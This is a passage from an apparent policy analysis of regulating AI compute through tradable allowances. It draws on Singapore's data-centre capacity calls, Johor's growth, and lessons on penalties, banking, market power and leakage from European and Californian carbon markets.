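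Without trading, operators could not correct a mistaken award by buying and selling capacity, so officials would have to pick those that can make the best use of the power. Because the capacity was split equally, the awards are unlikely to have matched exactly what each winner could use. One winner may have had customers for 70 MW and another for only 30 MW, while the fifth-best proposal got nothing, however close it came to winning.

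#### After the award

A competition rewards a firm once for the efficiency it promises, while an efficiency benchmark rewards it every year for the energy it saves. An operator that won a competition and later improved its PUE from 1.25 to 1.15 would lower its electricity bill, but it would not receive more capacity unless it won another call for applications.

The PUE condition is also easier to meet because it applies at full load. When the chips are less busy, some cooling and power equipment still runs as before, so the PUE worsens.

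Singapore has recently made it easier to enforce the commitments that companies make to win data-centre capacity. The Digital Infrastructure Bill, which parliament passed on 7 October 2026, requires operators to hold a licence for any data centre with a critical IT load of at least 3 MW, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* (2026). The government can turn a company's strategic, economic and green-energy commitments into licence conditions, as MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) explains. Lee's *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (2026) reports that fines can reach S$1 million or 10% of a firm's turnover in Singapore. The bill also introduces efficiency requirements for existing centres, which never had to compete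 for their capacity.

Operators that hope to win again have another reason to keep their promises, because the agencies will consider a third call in 18 to 24 months. But the calls come too close together for the agencies to learn much from the previous round. Equinix won in both calls, and it had not yet opened the centre it promised in the first when it won in the second. Koh reports that Equinix plans to open that centre by the end of 2026, more than three years after the first award.

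### Growth across the border

While Singapore limited the growth of its data centres, its neighbours built their own. Johor, in Malaysia, lies across a narrow strait to the north, and Batam and Bintan, in Indonesia's Riau Islands, are a short ferry ride to the south. The table shows the power available for computing equipment, combining DC Byte's mid-2025 figures with January 2025 figures from its *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025).

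| | Operating | Operating and planned |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, January 2025 | 1,072 MW | 1,517 MW |
| Johor, January 2025 | 397 MW | 3,782 MW |
| Johor, mid-2025 | 487 MW | 5,775 MW |
| Batam, mid-2025 | 8 MW | 463 MW |

The totals in the last column overstate what companies will build. About 60% of Johor's total was at an early stage, which DC Byte defines as lacking some of the elements a project requires. Finished centres also use less power than their permits allow. In April 2026, Malaysia's data centres were drawing 1,102 MW of an approved 2,050 MW, according to EdgeProp's *Malaysia's data centres using only half approved power, water capacity, says minister* (2026).

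Even so, the 1,102 MW was two and a half times the 434.5 MW that Malaysian centres used in December 2024, a figure from The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). Batam is growing quickly too, from a much lower base. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that a single AI data centre there now has 72 MW of computing equipment, nine times what the whole island had in operation a year earlier. In April 2026 another operator, DayOne, signed a power deal for a 450 MW centre, according to The Jakarta Post's *BP Batam, PLN sign deal to power city's second hyperscale data center* (2026).

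#### How much the pause explains

AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary of Singapore's pause and puts the benefit at US$35 billion. The timing is consistent with this, since Johor presumably had cheaper land than Singapore long before 2019, but DC Byte dates Johor's growth from 2021. Some companies built in neighbouring countries while Singapore was closed. According to Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme*, GDS started a 54 MW project in Johor in about 2021 and a 28 MW one in Batam in April 2022. It then won capacity in Singapore in 2023.

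But the pause cannot be the whole explanation, because Batam is also close to Singapore and had only 8 MW in operation three years after the pause ended. Johor had advantages that Batam lacked, including a land connection to Singapore. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024), a law firm's guide, attributes Johor's rise primarily to its location, abundant land and cheaper power, though it says the pause first drew operators' attention there. Malaysia has since added a special corporate tax rate of 5% for 15 years in the economic zone that Johor shares with Singapore.

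Most of the planned growth also came after the pause. Johor's total was a little over 1,500 MW in February 2024 (DC Byte, 2024) and almost four times that by mid-2025. Singapore did not tighten its limits in those months, and in May 2024 it announced that it would make at least 300 MW more available. Demand for AI is a likelier cause of the surge, although Singapore's limits were still tight enough to push much of that demand elsewhere.

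Singapore's 768 MW over five years averages about 150 MW a year. Part of that period fell within the pause, so the rate beforehand could have been as high as 250 MW a year. On a rough calculation, if Singapore had kept approving centres at those rates for six years, until mid-2025, it would have added about 840 to 1,460 MW more than the 80 MW it awarded.

| Johor's capacity in mid-2025 | MW | Singapore's missing capacity as a percentage |
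|---|---|---|
| Operating | 487 | Over 170% |
| Operating, under construction or committed | 2,284 | 37–64% |
| Everything, including early-stage plans | 5,775 | 15–25% |

Singapore's limits could account for everything that was running in Johor by then, but for no more than about a quarter of what companies had planned. This assumes that all the missing capacity went to Johor, though some would have gone to other countries and some would not have been built. However, Singapore's approvals had been accelerating before the pause, and the AI boom might have pushed them well above 250 MW a year. The pause probably started Johor's boom, and cheap land, cheap power and AI made it much larger than anything Singapore would have approved.

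The work that moved may not come back. DC Byte's *Singapore Data Centre Market Snapshot* (2025) forecasts that financial services and other work that needs fast responses will stay in Singapore, while Johor and the Riau Islands take the largest AI projects. Singapore's government seems to accept this. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre* (2023) lists links with data centres abroad among the strengths of the winning proposals. Singapore wanted to protect its own land and power and meet its own climate targets, and a centre in Johor helps with both. The same centre would be a failure for a government that wanted to reduce the world's energy use or slow down AI.

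Malaysia now faces the pressures that led Singapore to act. *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a forecast that data centres could account for about 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035. Johor has banned two categories of data centre that use extreme amounts of water, and new projects must show where their electricity will come from. Malaysia's prime minister said in early 2026 that the country had stopped new applications for centres unrelated to AI, some of which had come only for cheap water and power. AsiaOne quotes an analyst at the property firm Savills who already sees more interest in Thailand.

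## Running the market in allowances

A regulator that hands out tradable allowances has to issue them every year, collect them and punish firms that hand in too few. Officials in Singapore have no market to supervise because operators there cannot easily trade the capacity they win.

### The yearly cycle

Bornstein and Bedi outline such a cycle but give no dates and no figure for the penalty.

Europe's carbon market has a fuller timetable, set out in the European Commission's *Annual compliance cycle*. A factory's owner must get a monitoring plan approved before the year begins, then measure emissions throughout the year. An accredited verifier checks the owner's emissions report, which is due by 31 March the following year. By 30 September, the owner must surrender one allowance for each tonne emitted.

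An annual deadline for surrendering allowances would be slow for AI. A company that used compute in January 2026 would not have to surrender allowances for it until September 2027. If the company's compute use grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be using about five times as much by then. A compute regulator could instead require companies to surrender allowances every quarter.

The European timetable also allowed some borrowing. A firm short of allowances for 2005 could use its own 2006 allowances (Ellerman and Buchner, *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, 2006).

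### How large the penalty must be

In Europe, a firm that is short of allowances pays a fine and still owes the missing allowances the following year. If the fine replaced the allowances, firms would pay whichever was cheaper, so the fine would have to exceed the allowance price. Greenly, a carbon-accounting company, puts the 2026 fine at about €118 a tonne. Traders expected allowances to cost €78 to €90 that September, according to S&P Global's *EU allowances to remain well supported in Q4* (2026). A firm that saved €85 by not buying an allowance would pay the €118 fine and still have to buy the allowance later.

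The fine must be larger if the regulator might not notice the overuse. With an allowance price of $1 million, it would have to exceed these amounts:

| Chance of being caught | Fine on top of the missing allowance | Fine instead of the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $1m |
| 50% | $1m | $2m |
| 10% | $9m | $10m |

In Europe's first trading period, from 2005 to 2007, the fine was €40, according to DEHSt, Germany's emissions trading authority. Even so, the National Audit Office's *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2009) found only four cases in which British companies surrendered too few allowances. The fine was always above the allowance price, and companies had to have their emissions verified. Computation is harder to measure, so an AI regulator would need a larger fine relative to the price. It could set the fine at, say, five times the year's average allowance price, since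 a fixed sum might soon be too small.

Fines work less well if the cap is meant to prevent a dangerous training run. Surrendering allowances a year late does not undo the run, and a developer that expected the run to put rivals permanently behind might pay almost any fine. A safety regulator would do better to collect the allowances before a large run starts, and to have the power to stop a run if the developer has not surrendered enough of them.

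### How the price forms

A firm buys an allowance if the price is less than the profit the firm would lose by computing less. In an example with three invented firms, L, M and S, and a cap 10% below their energy use, the price settled at $1 million.

Small changes in demand can move this price a lot, because the number of allowances is fixed. If the three firms wanted to do 10% more computation, the price would rise to $1.8 million. If they wanted to do 10% less, they would already be at the cap and the price would fall to zero. Demand for AI computing can easily change by more than that in a year.

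### Europe's first cap

The European Union's carbon market had a loose cap between 2005 and 2007. Governments issued allowances for 6,542 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but companies emitted only 6,093 million, so 7% of the allowances were spare. Traders knew the size of the cap but not how much companies were emitting, and the allowance price peaked at €29.75 in April 2006.

Then countries began to publish their emissions for 2005. On 25 April, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their emissions were 7% and 15% below their allocations. France and part of Belgium followed with similar news. Ellerman and Buchner report that the price fell from €29.20 to €13.35 in four days. It later dropped almost to zero because companies could not carry their spare allowances into the next trading period (EDF and IETA, 2013).

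Spare allowances can mean that a cap was too loose, but as Ellerman and Buchner point out, a company that has cut its emissions in order to sell allowances also has some to spare. The National Audit Office reports that most experts blamed the surplus on over-allocation rather than successful cuts. The surplus varied widely between countries. In 2005, Lithuania's allocation was about twice its emissions, while Britain emitted 18% more than its allocation. British companies made up their shortage by buying allowances from abroad, and their emissions over the three years were slightly higher than the government had forecast they would be without the scheme.

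An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake, since it would have to forecast demand in a fast-growing industry that has never reported its computing in full. It could reduce the risk by requiring a year of audited reports before issuing any allowances.

A low price can also have other causes. *Market Creation Without Market Authority* (Abrell and Rausch, 2026) studies a planned European carbon market for buildings and road transport, where national rules will often require particular technologies. In its model, those rules make emission cuts more expensive but lower the allowance price, because people need fewer allowances. A shortage of chips or grid connections could likewise lower the price of compute allowances. Allowances would be almost worthless while companies were very short of computing power, and the cap would start to constrain companies only when the shortage ended.

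### Saving allowances for later

Banking, which means saving allowances for a later year, smooths price changes. Suppose L, M and S know they will want to do 10% more computation next year under the same cap. Without banking, the price would be $1 million this year and $1.8 million next year. With banking, they would save about nine allowances this year, and the price would be about $1.4 million in both years, ignoring interest. The combined cost of the cap would fall from $49 million to $45 million.

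Banking also keeps a temporary surplus from making allowances worthless, but the surplus then weakens later caps. European companies carried 1.75 billion allowances out of the second trading period, which included the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A surplus may weaken the cap again under the latest reform proposal. Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Out of balance* that saved and additional allowances could let companies emit twice the cap in 2040.

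A tonne of carbon dioxide does similar damage whether a factory emits it this year or next. A safety cap on compute is different because one very large training run may be more dangerous than several small ones.

Suppose five developers each receive allowances for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year and save half of them for four years. In the fifth year, each could use 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. If one of them bought all the others' allowances, it could do a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the yearly cap for the whole industry. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, an allowance saved for two years would achieve as much as nine used when issued. However, the developers would have computed less in the first four years, which might help a regulator that wanted time to prepare.

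#### Limits on saving

Allowances could expire after a year or two. This would limit the stockpile, but a surplus can become worthless as the expiry date approaches, as happened in Europe. A gentler rule would reduce the amount of compute that saved allowances cover each year. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the reduction would have to be two-thirds a year to offset the improvement.

A holding limit restricts how many allowances one company may own. California's carbon market limits both holdings and purchases at auction, according to IETA (2025), a trade association for emissions trading. But a developer could buy up to the holding limit, surrender those allowances for the first part of a run and then buy more, unless the regulator also counted surrendered allowances toward the limit.

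A limit on each training run deals with the danger most directly. If no run could exceed 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developers could save and trade allowances freely and still none could do a run of 3 × 10²⁷. The regulator would have to count all the computation that went into a model, including earlier stages of training, or developers would split one large run into several. A scheme meant only to save energy would need none of these limits.

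### Price floors and supply reserves

A regulator that auctions allowances can set a price floor by refusing to sell below a minimum price. California's February 2026 auction settled at the floor of $27.94, according to the EDF, an environmental group. By August, the price had recovered to $32.48 (Jones 2026, *California's latest cap-and-invest auction reflects growing market confidence and progress towards linkage*).

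Under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, the regulator would give away every allowance and so have none to withhold. It could instead keep some back for auction. If L, M and S wanted to do 10% less computation, the regulator would have to withhold about 5% of the cap to maintain a price floor of $500,000.

A reserve of extra allowances can restrain high prices. California offers allowances from its reserve after any auction in which the price reaches 60% of the reserve's lowest selling price, according to CARB's *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025). The state also holds a reserve sale each September, before companies have to surrender their allowances in November.

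Europe's Market Stability Reserve responds to the number of unused allowances instead of the price. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets out the current rules:

| Unused allowances in circulation | What happens over the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| Over 1,096 million | The reserve takes in 24% of them |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The reserve takes in the excess over 833 million |
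| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Under 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

The EU's carbon market had a surplus of 1,023 million allowances at the end of 2025, so governments will auction 190 million fewer in the year from September 2026. The rules also cancel any allowances in the market's reserve above 400 million, and the European Parliament puts the total cancelled so far at 3.2 billion. Allowances cost well under €10 when the EU agreed to create the reserve in 2015 (Budín, 2026, *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*). The reserve probably caused some of the price rise since then, though the cap was falling too.

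A safety regulator should be wary of releasing extra allowances when the price is high. The price of computation might rise sharply because AI had become good at AI research, which is when supporters of pacing would most want the cap to hold. The regulator could still keep a reserve of allowances set aside from within the cap, since releasing them would not take the total above the intended limit.

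### When a few developers dominate the market

In the examples so far, firms take the price of allowances as given. That assumption is doubtful in AI, where five companies own most of the computing power. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) showed that when one firm is large enough to move the price, its initial allocation affects how much every firm computes, so the independence property fails.

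Suppose that without a cap, a leading developer, Maple, would do 100 units of computation, and a group of small developers would do another 100 between them. Each unit needs one allowance, and the regulator issues 160, so the two sides must give up 40 units in total. For each side, the tenth unit given up is worth $1 million, the twentieth $2 million, and so on. The cheapest solution is for each side to give up 20 units, with allowances priced at $2 million each.

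| Maple's free allowances | 50 | 80 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple's trade if it cannot affect the price | buys 30 | none | sells 30 |
| Maple's actual trade | buys 20 | none | sells 20 |
| Allowance price | $1m | $2m | $3m |
| Maple's computation | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Small developers' computation | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Combined cost of the cap | $50m | $40m | $50m |

With 110 allowances, Maple could sell 30 for $2 million each. If it sells only 20, the price rises to $3 million, so it earns the same $60 million and keeps ten more allowances for its own use. With 50 allowances, it buys fewer than it otherwise would, to keep the price down. Only an allocation of 80 removes Maple's incentive to manipulate the price, because it then has no reason to trade. Montero (2009) cautions in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* that regulators rarely know enough to find this number, and that politics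 may stop them from using it if they do.

An efficiency benchmark can make the problem worse by turning a large, efficient firm into a large seller. Under the benchmark of 0.913, L would supply 91% of the allowances that M needed to buy, so L would have much more to gain from raising the price than it would under grandfathering.

Banking also helps large sellers more than large buyers. In a simulation Montero describes, a large firm that started with all the saved allowances raised the opening price by 55% and the total cost of compliance by 28%. When it started with none, it lowered the opening price by only about 4%, because other firms knew it would need more allowances later and held on to theirs.

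#### Withholding allowances from a rival

A large firm may also refuse to sell allowances in order to hurt a competitor. Hahn and Stavins trace this idea to *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989).

Suppose Maple has ten spare allowances, and its rival Willow needs 1.25 for each unit of computation. Willow could use them to do eight more units, each earning $4 million before the cost of allowances, so it would pay Maple up to $32 million for them. If Maple refuses to sell, Willow has to turn away the customers for those eight units. Maple takes on six of the units and makes $5 million on each unit. It uses only 4.8 allowances because its hardware is better.

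| | Maple sells | Maple refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Income from allowances | $32m | $0 |
| Profit from Willow's former customers | $0 | $30m |
| Gain from higher prices on Maple's other work | $0 | $10m |
| Total | $32m | $40m |

Refusing to sell allowances to Willow is worthwhile for Maple because customers then have less computing to choose from, so Maple can charge $100,000 more for each of the 100 units it already sells. Taking Willow's customers would not be enough on its own. Maple also has 5.2 allowances left over. The plan would fail if Willow could buy allowances from someone else, so it is more likely to work in a market with five developers than in one with hundreds of factories.

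Montero doubts that this motive changes trading much. In his numerical example, a firm that dominated both markets raised prices in both, yet traded exactly as many permits as a firm that dominated only the permit market. It had cut its production, so it needed fewer permits and had more to sell. He acknowledges that the exact match depends partly on the numbers he chose. Still, a regulator could not rely on trading volumes to detect this behaviour.

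Few allowance markets have been as concentrated as one for AI would be. Hahn and Stavins report that two companies made 75% of American chlorofluorocarbons when the United States introduced tradable allowances for those chemicals. Montero says that four firms received 43% of the permits issued for 1995 to 1999 in the American sulphur dioxide market.

The regulator could require all sales of spare allowances to go through an anonymous exchange, so that Maple could not refuse to sell to Willow in particular. Maple could still hold back all its spare allowances, but it would lose more money by doing so if they had an expiry date. Auctioning a large share of the allowances would help more, because Willow could then buy directly from the regulator, provided a purchase limit stopped Maple from buying them all.

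### Revising the cap and the benchmark

Europe's cap and benchmarks change slowly. Under the Commission's July 2026 proposal, the yearly reduction factor for the cap would be 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, according to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026). Benchmarks would tighten by 0.3% to 2% a year, Graichen and colleagues report. If AI hardware became 30% more efficient each year, an energy cap revised every two years would let computation grow by 69% between revisions.

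Yearly revisions would be better, and the regulator could make them predictable by publishing a formula based on the 23% yearly cut that offsets a forecast 30% gain in efficiency. If efficiency actually improved by 40%, firms could do about 8% more computation than planned, and the formula could correct the next year's cap. The same forecast could set the benchmark, which would avoid the delay of using last year's average.

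A formula would work less well for a FLOP cap, because it would have to track progress in algorithms, which is harder to measure and can come suddenly.

Firms respond to revisions before they happen. If they can save allowances and expect them to sell for $2 million each next year, an allowance is worth about $1.8 million today at 10% interest. If they see an even chance that the government will loosen the cap and make allowances worthless, today's value falls to about $0.9 million, and they have less reason to buy efficient chips now.

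European traders behave this way. Futures for the planned market in buildings and transport fell sharply on news that it would start late, S&P Global reported in November 2025. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances in its reserve, a milder change than some traders had already factored in, according to Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices*.

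An announcement can also cause a rush. A developer that learned in June that the limit on training would tighten in January would have six months to finish its largest run under the old rules.

Long notice suits a scheme meant to save energy because it helps companies plan for chips they will use for years. A safety regulator may need to act faster, as with the quarterly reviews in California's SB 27. If the regulator could also cancel saved allowances without notice, developers would be less inclined to stockpile them for one enormous run, but they would lose the protection that banking gives against sudden price rises.

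## Keeping computation from moving outside the cap

The more an allowance costs, the more a firm can save by computing where it doesn't need one. Economists call this leakage and measure it as the increase in computation outside the cap divided by the cut inside it. If covered firms do 10 fewer units of computation and 3 more units appear elsewhere, the leakage rate is 30%. Computation can leak to other countries or, within the same country, to uncapped uses, small firms and customers' own machines.

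### Building data centres abroad

A data centre abroad can serve most customers nearly as well as one at home, because a chatbot's answer contains little data and crosses a border in a fraction of a second. Training can happen anywhere with enough power and chips, because no customers are waiting for it. Companies have already got around a limit in Singapore by building data centres across the border in Johor.

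Moving chips that are already running is expensive, however. Suppose a one-kilowatt chip earns $2 an hour and allowances cost $200 per megawatt-hour, or 20 cents an hour for this chip. If it sat idle for three months during the move, its owner would lose about $4,400 and would need two and a half years of not paying for allowances to make that up.

Companies have to choose a site for new chips anyway. A company whose purchases grow 2.5-fold a year could have most of its computing outside the cap within a year by installing every new chip abroad. A steelmaker could not move nearly as fast because its furnaces last for decades.

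The company would first need a building and a grid connection abroad, and both can take years. It might also need permission to export the chips. Since November 2026, the United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. But *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The licence requirement would therefore do little to stop an American developer from escaping an American cap by building in Johor, Malaysia.

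### Renting chips abroad

Renting is quicker because someone else has already built the data centre. Chinese developers have used this route, though to get around export controls, not an allowance price. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for organisations that cannot import the best chips. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centres in Malaysia have become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies.

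A capped company could rent in the same way if it found enough spare capacity, which is scarce. It would also have to trust the foreign operator with its model's weights, and some countries require certain personal or government data to stay within their borders.

A company that already has data centres at home and abroad may be able to move computation outside the cap without renting or building anything. Suppose it does 50 units of customer inference at home and 50 units of training abroad. If it swaps them, it no longer needs any allowances under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, which exempts training. Yet it runs the same chips in the same buildings and uses as much electricity as before. Data laws might prevent some swaps, and so might the hardware, because training needs faster connections between chips than inference does. Capping both activities would remove the reason to swap.

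### Leaks within the country

A company can also save allowances by doing more training, which doesn't need them. If it trains a smaller model for longer, that model can answer as well as a larger one with fewer operations per query. Suppose a company's queries take 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, and a model half the size would halve that. If the extra training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, almost 90% of the saved computation would move to training. The company would need months to train the new model, and at some point a smaller model stops being good enough.

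Firms below the size threshold could take on customers that covered firms turn away. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP a year and a large company cut its inference by 7 × 10²⁵, eight firms just under the threshold could do all of that work. They could even use the large company's model under licence. To prevent this, the regulator could count all computation used to run a developer's model towards that developer's total. It could also make cloud companies responsible for allowances, since many small firms rent their chips, but the small firms would then pay for the allowances through higher rents.

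Customers could also leave AI companies and privately run "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone with suitable hardware to use. The regulator would have no sale to observe and too many users to inspect. The main limits on this shift are the price of the hardware and the quality of the models it can run.

Private use could waste a lot of energy, because a chip that handles one request at a time uses about 45 times as much energy per token as one that handles 64 together. If one in 45 of the requests displaced by the cap moved to chips used this way, they would use up all the energy the cap saved. The real effect would probably be smaller, because many people would run smaller models and large organisations could handle many requests together. Private use is less of a concern for a regulator that wants to slow AI development, since most people who run a finished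 model are not building a more powerful one.

### Whether free allowances keep companies at home

Bornstein and Bedi call the movement of computation abroad "AI leakage" and would give companies free allowances to prevent it. They draw this argument from carbon markets and do not estimate how many companies would leave or at what price.

L, the efficient firm in the earlier examples, still gains $800,000 for each unit of computation it moves abroad if the number of free allowances is fixed. The table compares this with the gain for M, the inefficient firm, and with the gains under the benchmark rule. It leaves out the costs of moving and assumes an allowance costs $1 million.

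| How firms get allowances | L's gain from moving | M's gain from moving |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | $800,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Free, fixed number | $800,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Free, 0.913 per unit computed at home | −$113,000 | $337,000 |

Even if the regulator cancelled the fixed allowances of any firm that left completely, L could keep its allowances by leaving one small data centre open and moving everything else. If allowances instead depend on how much computing a firm does in the home country, the firm loses 0.913 allowances for each unit it moves abroad. L would then lose money by moving, and M would gain about a quarter of what it would gain by moving under an auction.

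Fowlie makes the same distinction for American manufacturing. Giving firms more permits as their output rises keeps more production at home than auctioning permits or granting a fixed number, because it subsidises that production.

The benchmark rule would have to specify where computing must take place to count as output. Bornstein and Bedi define a company's output as the number of FLOP it uses, without saying where. If FLOP performed abroad counted, L could move all its work abroad, keep receiving 91.3 allowances a year and sell them all.

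#### Protecting the firms most likely to leave

To reduce leakage, Bornstein and Bedi suggest raising the assistance factor, which multiplies a company's allocation. M, the least efficient firm, would stop gaining from a move if its factor were 1.37, because it would then receive all 125 allowances it needs. But the example's cap is 191.7, so only 66.7 allowances would be left for the more efficient firms, L and S. If they shared these in proportion to output, they would receive about 0.61 per unit but need 0.8, so they would now gain by leaving.

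Lawmakers have tried to limit such help to industries that need it. Fowlie describes an American climate bill that passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate. It would have given output-based permits to industries whose energy or emissions costs were at least 5% of the value of their production and whose trade was at least 15% of the market. Industries with energy or emissions costs above 20% of the value of their production would have qualified regardless of trade.

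AI computing might have narrowly failed that test. For the chip that earns $2 an hour, electricity costs about 4% of revenue, or 4.8% after adding a fifth to the electricity cost for cooling and other overheads. But a test based on energy costs would be a poor guide to leakage under a tight compute cap, because allowances could cost far more than the electricity.

Fowlie finds that the benefits of output-based permits can exceed their costs in an industry that faces unregulated competition, depending partly on how readily customers switch to imports and how much foreign producers pollute. In AI, the subsidy helps the environment if it stops work from moving to coal-powered data centres abroad, but not if it leads to work that nobody would otherwise have done.

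### Evidence from Europe

Studies of Europe's carbon market have mostly found little relocation. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) studied 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, 261 of which had plants covered by the market. These companies already operated in several countries, so they could shift production easily. If the market had pushed production abroad, Europe's share of each company's emissions should have fallen faster in the regulated companies than in the others.

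Researchers found no sign that companies regulated under Europe's emissions cap moved their emissions elsewhere, even among energy-intensive companies, and ruled out a leakage rate above 14%. Regulated companies also reduced their emissions outside Europe, possibly because they developed cleaner technology for their European plants and then used it elsewhere.

The data began two years after the market opened, so the researchers could not compare companies before and after the opening. This is probably a minor problem, because allowances in the first trading period became almost worthless and gave companies little reason to move. The study also looked only within companies, which is a more serious gap because it would miss leakage if European companies lost customers to foreign competitors. However, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite other research that found no increase in Europe's net imports.

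Some studies did find that companies moved activity abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite Koch and Basse Mama (2016), who found that the market encouraged German multinationals to invest abroad. The effect was concentrated in a small group with relatively little capital in plants and equipment. Borghesi and colleagues (2020) found that Italian companies opened slightly more subsidiaries abroad, and that production in foreign subsidiaries rose by more. *Carbon leakage to developing countries*, by Kanzig, Marenz and Olbert, studies European carbon taxes instead. It estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in a multinational's exposure to these taxes raised emissions at its African subsidiaries by more than 1%.

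The European results are only mildly reassuring for AI. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude that "modest differences in carbon prices" do not cause leakage. A tight compute cap could cost firms much more than those differences do. Their theoretical model also suggests that AI computation would move abroad more easily. In the model, production moves only if a firm can substitute foreign production for home production more easily than its customers can do without the product. AI firms could probably make that substitution more easily than cement makers, because cement is heavy and costly to ship, while an AI model running on the same chips gives the same answers from anywhere.

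### Evidence from California

California's carbon market began in 2013, and firms could avoid it by moving production to another state. In *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021) studied 2,806 plants belonging to 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. They grouped the companies by whether they had trouble raising money, using measures from at least three years before the market began.

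| | Financially constrained companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from Californian plants, relative to plants elsewhere | −33% | No clear change |
| Emissions from plants in other states, relative to those of companies with no Californian plants | +29% | No clear change |
| Total emissions | Up by as much as 21% | No reduction |

The constrained companies moved production mainly to similar plants with spare capacity, so they did not have to build anything. The extra cost that caused this was fairly small, equivalent to a 4% rise in their interest payments. Companies with plenty of money could pay for permits and keep every profitable plant running, but Bartram and colleagues argue that constrained companies had to choose between plants.

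Relocation alone does not easily explain why total emissions rose. A company that moves production between equally clean plants emits the same total. Bartram and colleagues found that the shift came from changes in production rather than efficiency. Some constrained companies may have been expanding in other states for other reasons. The evidence is stronger that production moved than that the policy raised total emissions by a fifth.

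The study also suggests that free allowances may not be enough to keep production from moving. California tied industry's free permits to output, yet production still moved. Many plants emitted more than their free permits covered, so their owners could still save money by producing elsewhere, as M could in the example.

For AI, the result applies most directly to start-ups that are short of cash and rent from cloud companies with data centres in several places. These start-ups could move their computation without building anything. The largest companies can more easily afford allowances and have less idle capacity to move into while chips are scarce, though they could still swap training and inference between sites.

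### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison in one respect, because it is computation. Miners use specialised machines to compete for new coins by solving numerical puzzles. China shut the industry down in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining power fell from 44% in May to zero in July. Between April and August, the American share rose from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%. Worldwide mining fell sharply and took about half a year to recover.

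Some miners stayed in China. By September, the same estimates put China's share back at more than a fifth. The centre located miners by their internet addresses, which they can disguise, so some of those who seemed to have left had probably only hidden their location. Kazakhstan, meanwhile, ran short of electricity and cut off many of the miners who had moved there.

Mining is unusually easy to move. The machines need electricity and a basic internet connection, but they do not need fast links to each other or to be near customers. Many were made in China, so their owners did not need an American export licence. An AI company would find it harder to move a large cluster of Nvidia chips.

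The ban also meant that miners lost no income by moving, because their machines could not legally run at home. In the earlier example, the owner of an AI chip gave up $4,400 of income while it was in transit. Bitcoin mining is therefore better evidence about a very tight cap, which leaves chips idle, than about one that adds 10% to the cost of running them.

### Comparing the remedies

A regulator can give companies a reason to stay, charge for services wherever the computing happens, limit the supply of chips, or persuade other countries to adopt the same cap. The table shows how much each remedy would reduce each kind of leakage.

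| | Computing abroad | Uncapped uses | Firms below the threshold | Users' own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free allowances for home computing | Some | Little | Some | Some |
| Duties on services sold at home | A lot | None | None | None |
| Limits on chip supply | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Agreement between countries | A lot, among members | None | None | None |

Free allowances for home computing somewhat affect the last two columns because they keep covered firms' prices down, so fewer customers look for alternatives. Widening the cap to all computing would address uncapped uses directly.

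#### Charging where services are sold

Under a duty on services, anyone who sold AI services in the country would have to surrender allowances for the computation used to provide them, wherever it took place. Suppose L sells 60 of its 100 units of computation to customers at home and 40 to customers abroad. It would need 48 allowances for its home sales whether it computed at home or in Malaysia, so it would gain nothing by moving. Foreign competitors would also need allowances for their sales in the country.

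However, L's 40 units for foreign customers would be outside the cap. If the regulator also required allowances for those units when L computed them at home, L would have a reason to move them abroad.

The regulator would also have to find out how much computation a foreign company used for each sale without being able to inspect its data centre. It could assume that the company had inefficient hardware unless the company proved otherwise. Trade law is another obstacle. Fowlie notes that the World Trade Organization might rule against similar charges on carbon-intensive imports.

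Charging for services does not suit a cap on research, because a company may use a model internally for months before it sells anything. The government could refuse to let a company sell a model developed outside the cap, but by then the model would already exist.

#### Controlling chips at the source

Few companies can make the best AI chips, so governments can limit how many reach a country. An American rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 limits shipments of an approved chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. It also requires the buyer to screen its remote users.

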